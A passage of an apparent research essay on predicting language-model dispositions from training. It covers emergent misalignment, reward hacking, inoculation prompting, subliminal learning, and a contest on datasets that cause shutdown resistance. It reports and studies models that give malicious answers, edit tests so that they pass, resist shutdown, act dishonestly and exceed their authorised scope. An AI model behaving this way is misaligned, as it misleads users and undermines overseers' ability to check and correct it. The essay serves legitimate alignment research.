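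Springer and colleagues also derived the effect in a linear model that learns features one after another. The mode equation for deep linear networks gives a simple version. Suppose a mode's two layer weights have product s, the mode's strength, and random noise with variance ε² disturbs each weight. Learning the mode lowers the loss by s²/2, but once the network has learned it, the noise adds sε² to the loss. With ε² = 0.09, learning a mode of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, and the noise adds back 0.09. For a mode of strength 0.1, the loss falls by 0.005 and the noise adds 0.009, so the disturbed network would do better without it. Since networks learn weak modes last, long pretraining eventually adds features that increase the disturbed network's loss. The mode equation dates from 2013, but Springer and colleagues published their theory only when they reported the effect.

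OLMo-7B showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen less data relative to its size. OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-7B had seen only about 430. If this ratio sets the threshold, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, with about 170, would be far below it, and Llama 3 8B, with about 1,900, would be close to it. Nobody has shown that it does, however, and the threshold probably also depends on how strongly fine-tuning changes the weights.

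Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, with Springer's help setting up the fine-tuning. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned model's loss on new Anthropic-HH conversations kept improving, but its loss on a different instruction dataset got worse. Its win rate against a model fine-tuned on that other dataset also fell, from 14% to 9%, but both models started from the same checkpoint, so the opponent may just have improved faster.

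The mathematics model in the chess study gained from longer pretraining even after reinforcement learning. This does not contradict the effect, because the model was trained on only about 200 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which changes the weights less and so might do less harm to a sensitive model.

### What released checkpoints cannot separate

Most of these comparisons rest on a single run of each stage. Tülu 3.1 had one SFT run, one DPO run and one RLVR run, in that order, with different data and settings in each. The fall in effective rank during RLVR could therefore come from the reward, the choice of prompts, or the DPO stage just before it. Rerunning the stages with another seed would show how much the curve varies, but would not identify the cause of the fall.

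A few public models skipped a stage. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so earlier SFT cannot explain its unchanged weights. Zhu and colleagues also used two models that other researchers had trained from the same 14-billion-weight base, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. The two had similar mathematics scores at the end, but models in such a pair can still differ in data and learning rate. None of the released families examined here has a version with the same stages in a different order. Song and colleagues could compare staged and mixed training because they trained their own small models.

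Of the releases that would help, a set of post-training runs from one base model would take the least compute. It would include several seeds for the usual order of stages and further runs that omit SFT or DPO or swap their order. Post-training was only a small part of the Olmo 3 schedule, so each extra run would take far less compute than a new model. One of these runs should use the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning, and the same learning rate where both remain stable. To settle questions about precision, developers would have to save the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's state at regular intervals, not just the rounded weights.

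Testing the harm from long pretraining requires a different kind of release, in which developers branch one pretraining run at several token counts, lower the learning rate to zero on each branch, and then give every branch identical post-training. Developers of closed models could contribute without publishing weights by running the same measurements on their own checkpoints and reporting the results by stage.

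## Predicting loss versus predicting dispositions and goals

Effective rank and the share of unchanged weights measure how much a training stage altered a network, but not what the model will now tend to do. Benchmark scores tell us more about behavior, but they mostly measure what a model can do when asked. Developers also want to know, preferably before training, whether a model will deceive users or cheat on its tasks, but few theories of training make predictions about this.

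### Dispositions and goals

To measure a disposition (a stable tendency to act in a certain way), a researcher chooses a behaviour B and a distribution Q of situations, including some absent from training, and computes

d(π) = average of π(B | x) over situations x drawn from Q

A model has the disposition if d is clearly higher than in a comparison model and stays higher when the researcher rewords the prompts or takes them from another source. The choice of Q matters because a model may flatter users who ask about physics but not those who ask about cooking.

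A goal is a disposition towards an outcome, so an agent with a goal changes its actions when the route to that outcome changes. In experiments by Elliott and colleagues, a simulated mouse at first moved up or left at random, which showed only a disposition to make certain moves. Once it had learned to go straight to the cheese, its moves differed from grid to grid but the outcome stayed the same. This behaviour is consistent with a goal, and a stricter test would block the usual path and check whether the mouse finds another.

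The same test works for language models. A model that puts security flaws in all its code has a disposition. If it does so only when nobody is likely to check, and tries something else once a scanner catches the flaws, a goal explains its behaviour better. Most experiments on this subject score single answers to single questions, which can show that a model has a disposition but can hardly show that it has a goal.

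### Why loss determines neither

Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model when a program passes its tests. Policy P always repairs the program. Policy Q edits the tests when it has permission and otherwise repairs the program. If the test files are read-only throughout training, P and Q behave identically and receive the same reward, but they differ as soon as a user grants write access. Allowing edits in 1% of the training tasks would not make their rewards differ, because edited tests also pass. Similarly, two different rules fitted every training string in Wang and Murfet's bracket data.

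The starting weights, the data and the learning rule still determine which policy training ends with, so a theory of training could in principle predict it. A theory that predicts only the loss or the reward cannot predict which one results, because both policies have the same loss or reward.

Averaging also hides rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in a million, and training raises that token's log-probability by 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Its probability rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, enough to take it from 0.5% to 74%. The average loss falls by 5/1,000,000, or 0.000005. A loss-curve forecast would need to be accurate to the sixth decimal place to detect this change, and if the held-out text never contains the situation, the loss does not change at all.

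Loss can still be informative about a model's dispositions once the dataset is known. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data, such as risky financial advice, and in most cases misaligned answers to other questions became more common as the training loss fell. The learning schedule made little difference. Here the loss measures how thoroughly the model has learned from data already known to cause harm, but it does not identify which datasets are harmful.

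Forecasts of performance have a similar limit. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a fine-tuning run from a description of the dataset and a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its method beat extrapolation from early training. But it predicts a score that the developer has already decided to measure, so it could miss an unwanted disposition that nobody thought to test for.

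### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. The second control suggests that the apparent reason for an answer can matter as much as its content.

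Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with team member Owain Evans, gives examples of such models' output, such as a suggestion to steal cargo from ships and a guest list for a historical dinner party with Hitler's cabinet on it.

Emergent misalignment can arise without harmful training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect.

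The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Afterward, 4.48% of its answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were both coherent and misaligned. Across several models and datasets, rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice written as code, cut the rate by 52.5% on average.

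Nobody seems to have forecast the original result. Li and colleagues report that its discoverers came across it by accident, and the explanations followed.

### Cheating in reinforcement learning and stories in pretraining

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their model learned to cheat in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, and it also became misaligned more broadly. The rewarded data at this stage were the model's own answers, so nobody could have inspected them all before training.

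By then the work on insecure code had given researchers a reason to look for such an effect, so its direction was less surprising than it would have been a year earlier. But no one appears to have published an estimate of its size in advance.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the hypothesis that text describing AI systems as badly behaved teaches models to behave that way, by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour more common, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. The hypothesis correctly predicted the direction of the effect across both stages, but did not specify how large it would be.

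### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then leaves that instruction out when the model is used. Tan and colleagues first tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

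They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In all three cases, the instruction almost completely removed the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. On the insecure code, a more specific instruction, that the model's code often contained a subtle error, also worked. A control instruction with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not.

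Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the data less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The SFT gradient roughly explains why, since it is smaller for answers that are already likely. If an instruction raises the probability of a demonstrated answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.99 to 0.1. How far the remaining change spreads to prompts without the instruction depends on the kernel between the two kinds of prompt, which this calculation leaves out.

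To test the explanation further, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use capitals when the prompt called it Alice and Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations. The explanation also fits the earlier finding about educational code, though only in hindsight. It does not yet explain why the instruction "You write insecure code" can still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model.

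In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that an instruction inoculates better the more strongly it elicits the unwanted behaviour from the original model. Developers can use this to rank instructions before training, but only for a behaviour they have already identified.

### Forecasts from a model's activations

A more ambitious approach is to run the training data through the original model and look for signs of a future disposition in its activations. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this purpose. To find the vector for evil, they run a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, then subtract the average activations of the second run from those of the first to get a direction v that represents the trait.

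To screen a dataset, a researcher projects the activations of the training answers and of the model's own answers to the same prompts onto v, then compares the averages. If the training answers average 2.0 and the model's own answers average 0.5, the difference of 1.5 suggests that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait. The researcher has to choose the trait first, so the method cannot predict changes in traits that nobody has identified.

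Li and colleagues use a simpler quantity that needs no trait vector, the distance (one minus cosine similarity) between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. They fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, then had another model rate the answers to 822 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before.

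The distance uses only information available before training, but the test was set up in its favor. The main result uses the layer with the best correlation in each case and averages the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes noise. The distance also predicts only which prompts will go wrong after training on harmful data, not whether a given dataset will do harm.

Li and colleagues consider their results evidence against the view that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. When they told models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the results with the evil instruction varied widely between models. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while for Gemma the two correlations had opposite signs.

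Their evidence against a single misalignment direction is stronger. In Olmo models trained on medical and financial advice, the extracted directions were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%. A fixed direction that works on one dataset may therefore mislead on another.

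Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, produce an actual rate as their forecast. They average the original model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions, and count the answers that show the behaviour. On Qwen3-14B this took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning on one of the datasets. Annotators and language models had screened the data to remove any visible link to the intended bias. The table shows how often the model named each target as its favourite, in per cent:

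| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close, the third is in the right direction but misses most of the change, and the last is in the wrong direction. The mean error is about 40 percentage points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change. Wang and colleagues tried several multiples and used the best result as the forecast, so even this small advantage may be smaller on a new dataset.

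On safety tests, their forecasts missed by 4.0 points on average across four datasets, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. The method correctly ranked the two instruction-following datasets against each other, and the two code datasets as well. But it predicted that the instruction data would do more damage than the code data, when in fact the code data did more.

### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

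Those screened datasets build on subliminal learning, in which a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and proved a theorem about when it should happen. The theorem is one of the few results that derive the transfer of a disposition from the training equations.

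Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and further training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J · Δ, where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. One step of training on the teacher's output with squared error changes the student's weights by

δ = η (J · Δ) J

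The dot product of this change with the teacher's is δ · Δ = η (J · Δ)², which is never negative. To first order, training on any input moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it at the same distance. If Δ came from a gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step cannot raise that loss.

A network with two weights shows how a trait can pass from teacher to student this way. Suppose a preference for pandas depends only on the second weight, and the teacher's training changed the weights by (0, 0.1). The output on a number sequence has the gradient (1, 0.5), so the teacher's output shifts by 0.05. A student trained on this output with a learning rate of 1 changes its weights by (0.05, 0.025). Its preference for pandas rises by 0.025, a quarter of the teacher's increase, although it saw no examples about pandas.

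The result depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a student with other initial weights, the preference for pandas might have the gradient (0.2, −1), and the same change in weights would lower that preference by 0.015. Developers can therefore use the theorem as a warning about training a model on the outputs of another model with the same starting weights. However, the theorem covers only one small step, much like the linearized description of fine-tuning. It doesn't predict the size of the effect after a full run or which hidden traits the teacher has.

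### Reading preference data before DPO

Preference data are easier to analyse because each pair shows what training will reinforce and what it will discourage. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examined the Olmo team's open preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features. Most of the features are zero at any time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

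They collect features that tend to occur together into groups. For each group and each pair of responses, they count the features active only in the preferred response, subtract those active only in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the group. This gives a score u. They then sort the pairs into clusters by topic and compute

Δ = average u inside the cluster − average u outside it

Suppose a group has ten features, and a typical pair in one cluster has four of them active only in the preferred response and one active only in the rejected response. Then u is 0.3. If the average elsewhere is 0.1, Δ is 0.2, and DPO is predicted to strengthen the concept on that topic. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes general differences, such as preferred responses being longer.

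To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, applied DPO, and compared the features in the model's answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual ones. A second version of the method, which predicts responses to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so some predicted effects were probably too small to detect. The test prompts came from the same preference dataset, so neither figure measures how well the predictions hold on unfamiliar prompts.

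One prediction did hold up on separate safety benchmarks. The analysis found pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's refusals. After DPO, models from several families refused fewer of the benchmarks' harmful requests. In the Olmo team's evaluation of Olmo 3 Think, however, the safety average hardly changed during DPO (64.8 to 65.3), so the size of the decline may depend on the benchmark or the version of the data.

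The method also flagged flattery in answers about physics, fan fiction on questionable themes, recognition of benchmark questions, and added links on sensitive topics. All four increased after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues present these as some of their most interesting cases, so it is unclear what share of all the predictions came true.

They also tried to prevent the predicted changes, as patterning does by choosing data. Subtracting a multiple of a concept's score from the reward most consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here. Among the four more specific behaviours, even the best intervention produced a statistically reliable reduction only in the added links. Predicting a behaviour correctly therefore did not always make it easy to control.

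### Results from artificially trained models

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results depend on how the quirk was trained in. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models of about one billion weights each, using seven training methods, and adjusted the runs so that each quirk appeared about equally often across methods.

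One test used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in student models that had learned the quirk by imitating a directly trained model's answers. Its success rate averaged 10.8% in models whose quirk came from modified data within Olmo's ordinary DPO stage, which is closer to how an accidental disposition might arise.

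The training method that made a quirk easiest to find also varied with the quirk and the base model. The researchers tested the effect of shuffling the training data on one quirk and found little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. The students had different base models from their teachers, which ruled out subliminal learning as a complication.

These tests are about finding a disposition after training, but forecasting methods face a similar risk. A method that works on data written to produce one strong quirk may fail on a real training mixture, where the relevant examples are scattered among millions of others.

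### A forecasting contest

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a fair contest so far. They built an automated search for small SFT datasets, of about 150 examples each, that look ordinary but produce an unexpected behaviour. The search found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown, displays of distress, and acting as if it were the nineteenth century.

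The search used only a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, but 72% of the datasets also produced their target behaviour in all five other models tested, two of them from the Llama family. Shared starting weights cannot explain effects that carry over to an unrelated model, so the theorem on subliminal learning does not cover most of these cases. The transfer also suggests that a forecaster could learn much from the data alone.

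In the contest, machine learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 guesses. Many datasets turned out to produce several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted any of them as correct:

| Forecaster | Any behaviour the dataset produced | The exact target |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
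| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column overstates the forecasters' skill. Two-thirds of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, so someone who always predicted an increase would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually predicted an increase when it missed the exact target. The second column is a better measure of skill, and there the language model did far better than the people.

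The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so the scores do not show how predictable ordinary data are. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same dataset again, so even a perfect forecaster would miss some cases.

### Finding dispositions by testing

In practice, developers mostly discover dispositions after training. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI found this before the planned public release, but it had already paid for the training.

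Ye and colleagues describe a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after deployment and took it into account when it trained Opus 4.8.

Tests can also miss rare behaviours. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that evaluations may cover only thousands of examples, far fewer than a deployed model will encounter. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 answers, 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of catching it, while ten million single-answer conversations would contain about 100 cases. Better extrapolation from tests would help, but it still requires a trained model.

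### What a fair test would require

A fair test would fix every choice before training starts, including the layer, the scaling factor and the list of behaviours. The forecaster would see the training data and the starting model, then give a probability or rate for each behaviour. Someone else would choose the datasets and include many that have no side effects, because a method that flags every dataset is of little use to a developer.

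Scoring would have to reward calibrated probabilities. If 10 of 100 datasets cause a behaviour, a forecaster who always says no is right 90% of the time without being able to tell which datasets cause it. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, rewards forecasters who can tell them apart, with lower scores being better. Giving every dataset a probability of 10% scores 0.09, while giving 70% to the ten that cause the behaviour and 5% to the others scores 0.011. The natural baselines are a forecast of no change, the average rate across datasets, and a strong language model's forecast from reading the data alone.

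Each dataset should go through several training runs, because if an effect appears in only half of them, there is no single correct answer to whether the dataset produces it. The test prompts should also differ from the training data in topic and format, because Li and colleagues' results show that the harm varies with how far the prompts are from that data.

Researchers who train a model to predict its own behaviour must measure that behaviour again after the training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to make such predictions and found that the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour. A tuned Llama model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the fine-tuning.

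Reinforcement learning would be the hardest case, because most of its training data does not exist before training starts. The forecaster would have only the prompts, the reward and the starting checkpoint, and would need to predict both which answers the model will find and what it will learn from them. Testing for a goal would also require changing how the model can reach an outcome, for example by removing its write access to the tests, and having the forecaster predict what the model will try next.

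## Whether a theory of training is a good investment for alignment

No theory of training yet forecasts a model's dispositions reliably. Anyone who funds such a theory for the sake of AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers and users intend) is therefore betting on future results. The bet pays off if five claims hold:

1. Training produces dispositions lawfully.
2. Researchers can find the laws.
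3. They can find them in time.
4. Developers who knew the laws would act differently.
5. The gain in safety would exceed any gain in capabilities.

Each claim matters only if the ones before it hold. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at 33% for all five. At 60% each, the combined chance is 8%. Even a chance that low could justify a small field, and Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that this one has the equivalent of only 10 to 50 people working full-time.

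### Regularities across models

For a theory of training to be useful for alignment, a model's dispositions have to depend on things a researcher can describe before training, and not mainly on accidents such as the random seed. It is not enough that the same code, data and seed give nearly the same weights each time, which makes training lawful only in a trivial sense.

Simon and colleagues cite similarities between networks as evidence of such regularity. Diffusion models turn random noise into images, and models with quite different architectures have produced nearly identical images from the same noise. In *Learning Mechanics*, an interview that the AI company Imbue recorded to accompany the paper, co-author Daniel Kunin describes a case in which the models were also trained on different datasets. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, objects that the datasets must have been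 similar, because a model trained only on red images cannot match one trained only on blue ones.

Dispositions show some of the same regularity. In Ye and colleagues' forecasting contest, most of the datasets had the same side effect in every model tested, including models from another family.

But models can share knowledge and still behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so generalise differently. Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. And some of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found did not reappear when they trained on the same data again. The laws may therefore give only probabilities, such as a 60% chance that a dataset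 makes a model dishonest. A developer could still act on that, so this is probably the safest of the five claims.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors published in April 2026, is the fullest recent case that researchers can find the laws. It proposes the name learning mechanics for the theory, by analogy with the mechanics of physics, and offers five lines of evidence that one is emerging:

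- Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
- Limits such as infinite width make real networks easier to analyse.
- Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as the loss.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training.
- Different networks show the same phenomena.

One of the empirical laws, the "edge of stability", is an example of success because researchers found it by experiment and theorists later explained much of it. Suppose the loss along one direction in the weights is ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η (200 when η = 0.01), this factor is below −1, and w swings from side to side in growing steps. When researchers measured real networks trained on the full dataset at each step, the largest curvature rose during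 training and then levelled off close to 2/η. How this affects what a network learns is still an open question.

Simon and colleagues expect the theory to describe coarse aggregate statistics and to predict the average case accurately rather than give worst-case guarantees. They also address the objection that people have already tried to build such a theory for decades. They reply that large networks worth studying are recent, that experiments are now cheap, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

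In *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review on the Alignment Forum, LawrenceC (2026) finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for its usefulness or breadth. In his view, the field has mostly explained results that experimenters already had. He treats muP, the rule for transferring learning rates between model sizes, as the main exception, but says people can also derive such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. From talking to engineers, he concludes that academic theories of this kind have not helped with language models in practice.

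That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the published recipes that use variants of muP. Jamie Simon told Imbue that the method was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and is now part of how people think about scaling. LawrenceC's point about timing holds up better. For example, theories of sparse weight updates and of the harm from long pretraining came after the measurements.

The agenda itself has a more serious gap for language models trained in several stages. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, and none is about training in stages. Reinforcement learning appears in only one, in a closing question about whether solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning could apply to it. Researchers could succeed in all ten directions and still leave most of post-training unexplained.

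### The argument for a theory of data

A commenter on LawrenceC's review instead infers from the weak applications that the missing complexity lies in the data, since theorists' sophisticated accounts of the learning process have been very hard to connect to frontier models. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out from the tasks' loss functions alone.

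LawrenceC disputes the inference. Researchers showed in 2016 that networks can fit random labels, so it was already clear that a theory of generalization would have to refer to what the network is learning. He also points out that generalization depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. And he sees no reason to expect more from a theory of data if theories of learning have been so little use.

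Simon and colleagues answer that researchers need both, and they list what a theory of natural data would look like among their open questions. Kunin goes further in the Imbue interview, saying that data is probably the most important piece of the puzzle and admitting that theorists sometimes leave it until last.

The commenter's argument is stronger for dispositions. Training on insecure code made models malicious, but training on the same kind of code did not when the data presented it as educational. Width, learning rate and curvature don't capture that difference. In the forecasting contest, a language model with no theory of training did far better than the researchers. It used only samples of the data, but it could interpret what they meant.

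A theory of data would not be enough for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data as it trains. Researchers would have to predict that data from the starting policy and the reward, which requires a theory of learning.

### Ten years of theory and two years of automation

Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve their open directions within the next decade, by about 2036. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than two years after Simon and colleagues published their list. OpenAI announced this target in October 2025 and repeated it in September 2026 in "Research acceleration".

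The history of muP suggests that ten years is not overly cautious. Choosing a learning rate is easier than predicting a disposition, but the muP tuning method still came four years after Jacot and colleagues' result on infinitely wide networks. The first proof of learning-rate transfer took another three years and covers only deep linear networks.

The main reply is that automated researchers could speed up theory too. Suppose the open directions need ten years of work at the present pace, starting in April 2026. About eight years of work would remain in March 2028. If automated researchers then took over, they would finish around the start of 2029 at ten times the present pace, or in 2032 at twice the pace. But the same systems would also speed up capabilities work, so theory would advance relative to capabilities only if developers gave it a larger share of the automated effort or automation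 sped it up more than other research.

Automated researchers might speed up work on a theory of training more than other alignment research, because experiments on small networks take little compute and a proof or a numerical prediction is easier to check than a claim that a model is honest. But automated researchers may also invent new training methods, and a theory of the 2026 pipeline could be out of date before anyone completes it.

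Simon and colleagues think AI alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. They expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, at least for a transitional period. They add that people will need to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can understand gives them "a foot in the door". LawrenceC considers this their weakest reply, largely because he doubts that current work is useful.

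The point about oversight seems stronger than he allows, because someone will have to judge the training recipes that automated researchers propose. A theory could help them do this without relying on claims made by the system that wrote the recipe. The theory would have to predict the model's dispositions, such as honesty, as well as its loss, because a recipe that produced a capable but dishonest model would pass a check based on loss alone.

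OpenAI's date is a company's target and the theorists' date is an expectation about their own field, so either could slip by years. If automation is late, long-term theory has more time to produce useful results. *Timaeus in 2024*, the annual review of a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, describes hedging by choosing some projects that would be useful on short timelines and others that would be useful on long ones. For 2025, the organisation emphasised techniques for current and near-future frontier models.

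### What developers would do with the laws

Developers change their plans when they learn that training has gone wrong. Anthropic did so after learning that a dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A reliable warning beforehand would probably have led it to make the same change one model earlier.

It is less clear that learning mechanics would supply such warnings. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal mechanisms of trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from this last field.

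Their safety case is therefore indirect. They argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI and that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate. A theory could identify the variables that matter. Regulators now have little to use beyond raw quantities such as training tokens and compute. A theory could also test the assumptions of interpretability research, for example that a network stores each concept as a direction in its activations. Speaking of the uses for policy, Simon told Imbue that he is "never quite sure how much to make this a central motivation".

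LawrenceC adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying the algorithms inside a particular network, so it could not be a rigorous tool for auditing that network. Its emphasis on average cases is also a problem, because averages hide rare dispositions, which can do great harm in a widely used model.

A theory of training could contribute to alignment indirectly, as physics helps biologists without explaining behaviour. But getting from a law about curvature to a decision about a dataset takes several steps, and nobody has yet completed them all.

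### Developmental interpretability

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and their colleagues at Timaeus and elsewhere propose a shorter path, developmental interpretability, which mainly uses singular learning theory to study how structures form inside a network during training. Its supporters hope to predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge and to intervene as early as possible if training starts to produce deception or unwanted values.

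Hoogland observes in *SLT for AI Safety* that, as of 2025, developers aligned models with essentially the same methods they used to make them more capable, and that the main difference was the choice of training data. The practical question is therefore which data to use, and answering it requires knowing how data determine the algorithms a model learns and how those algorithms behave in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot provide assurance about a widely deployed, generally intelligent system.

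In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compared today's developers to the builders of early steam engines, who needed a science of engines to prevent disasters. The comparison makes the case for theory vivid, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in engine safety came from theory rather than from inspection and better materials.

This programme is a better answer than learning mechanics to LawrenceC's objection about auditing, because it studies particular networks and aims to control what they learn. Wang and Murfet steered small models towards one of two rules through their initial choice of data. They plan to adjust the data as training proceeds, which would suit a pipeline with several stages much better.

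The main doubt is whether the theory works for large models. Murfet and his colleagues reported that in 2024 they had extended key techniques to models with billions of parameters, but Ji and colleagues later found that standard sampler settings gave misleading measurements in a one-billion-parameter model. The local learning coefficient also does not identify what a network has learned. Because the theory describes a Bayesian learner, researchers still have to check whether each success in a small network holds in a large one.

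### Cheaper training runs

A theory of training could do harm if it mainly helps developers build more powerful models sooner. This objection has some force, because the clearest practical success so far, muP, made large training runs cheaper to tune, and no comparable success has yet made a frontier model safer.

Simon and colleagues list better performance for the same compute, faster convergence and less tuning among their practical goals. Albrecht says in the Imbue interview that theory may make training only 10% more efficient, or may show that the field has been doing things wrong and lead to a huge shift. The second possibility should worry a funder who thinks capabilities are already advancing too fast.

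Developmental interpretability has the same problem. *Announcing Timaeus* acknowledges that fundamental progress in the field could also advance capabilities. The technique that made Wang and Murfet's models learn the intended rule also made a useful circuit form earlier in a language model. A method for choosing what a network learns can be used for any goal, including raising benchmark scores.

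How much academic theory speeds up capabilities depends on what developers would have done without it. Simon describes large teams at the leading companies that measure how every hyperparameter scales with every other. Zhou and colleagues got better results from a learning rate fitted to small runs than from an extended version of muP. Without muP, developers would probably have found adequate settings at a higher cost, so it sped up capabilities less than its popularity suggests.

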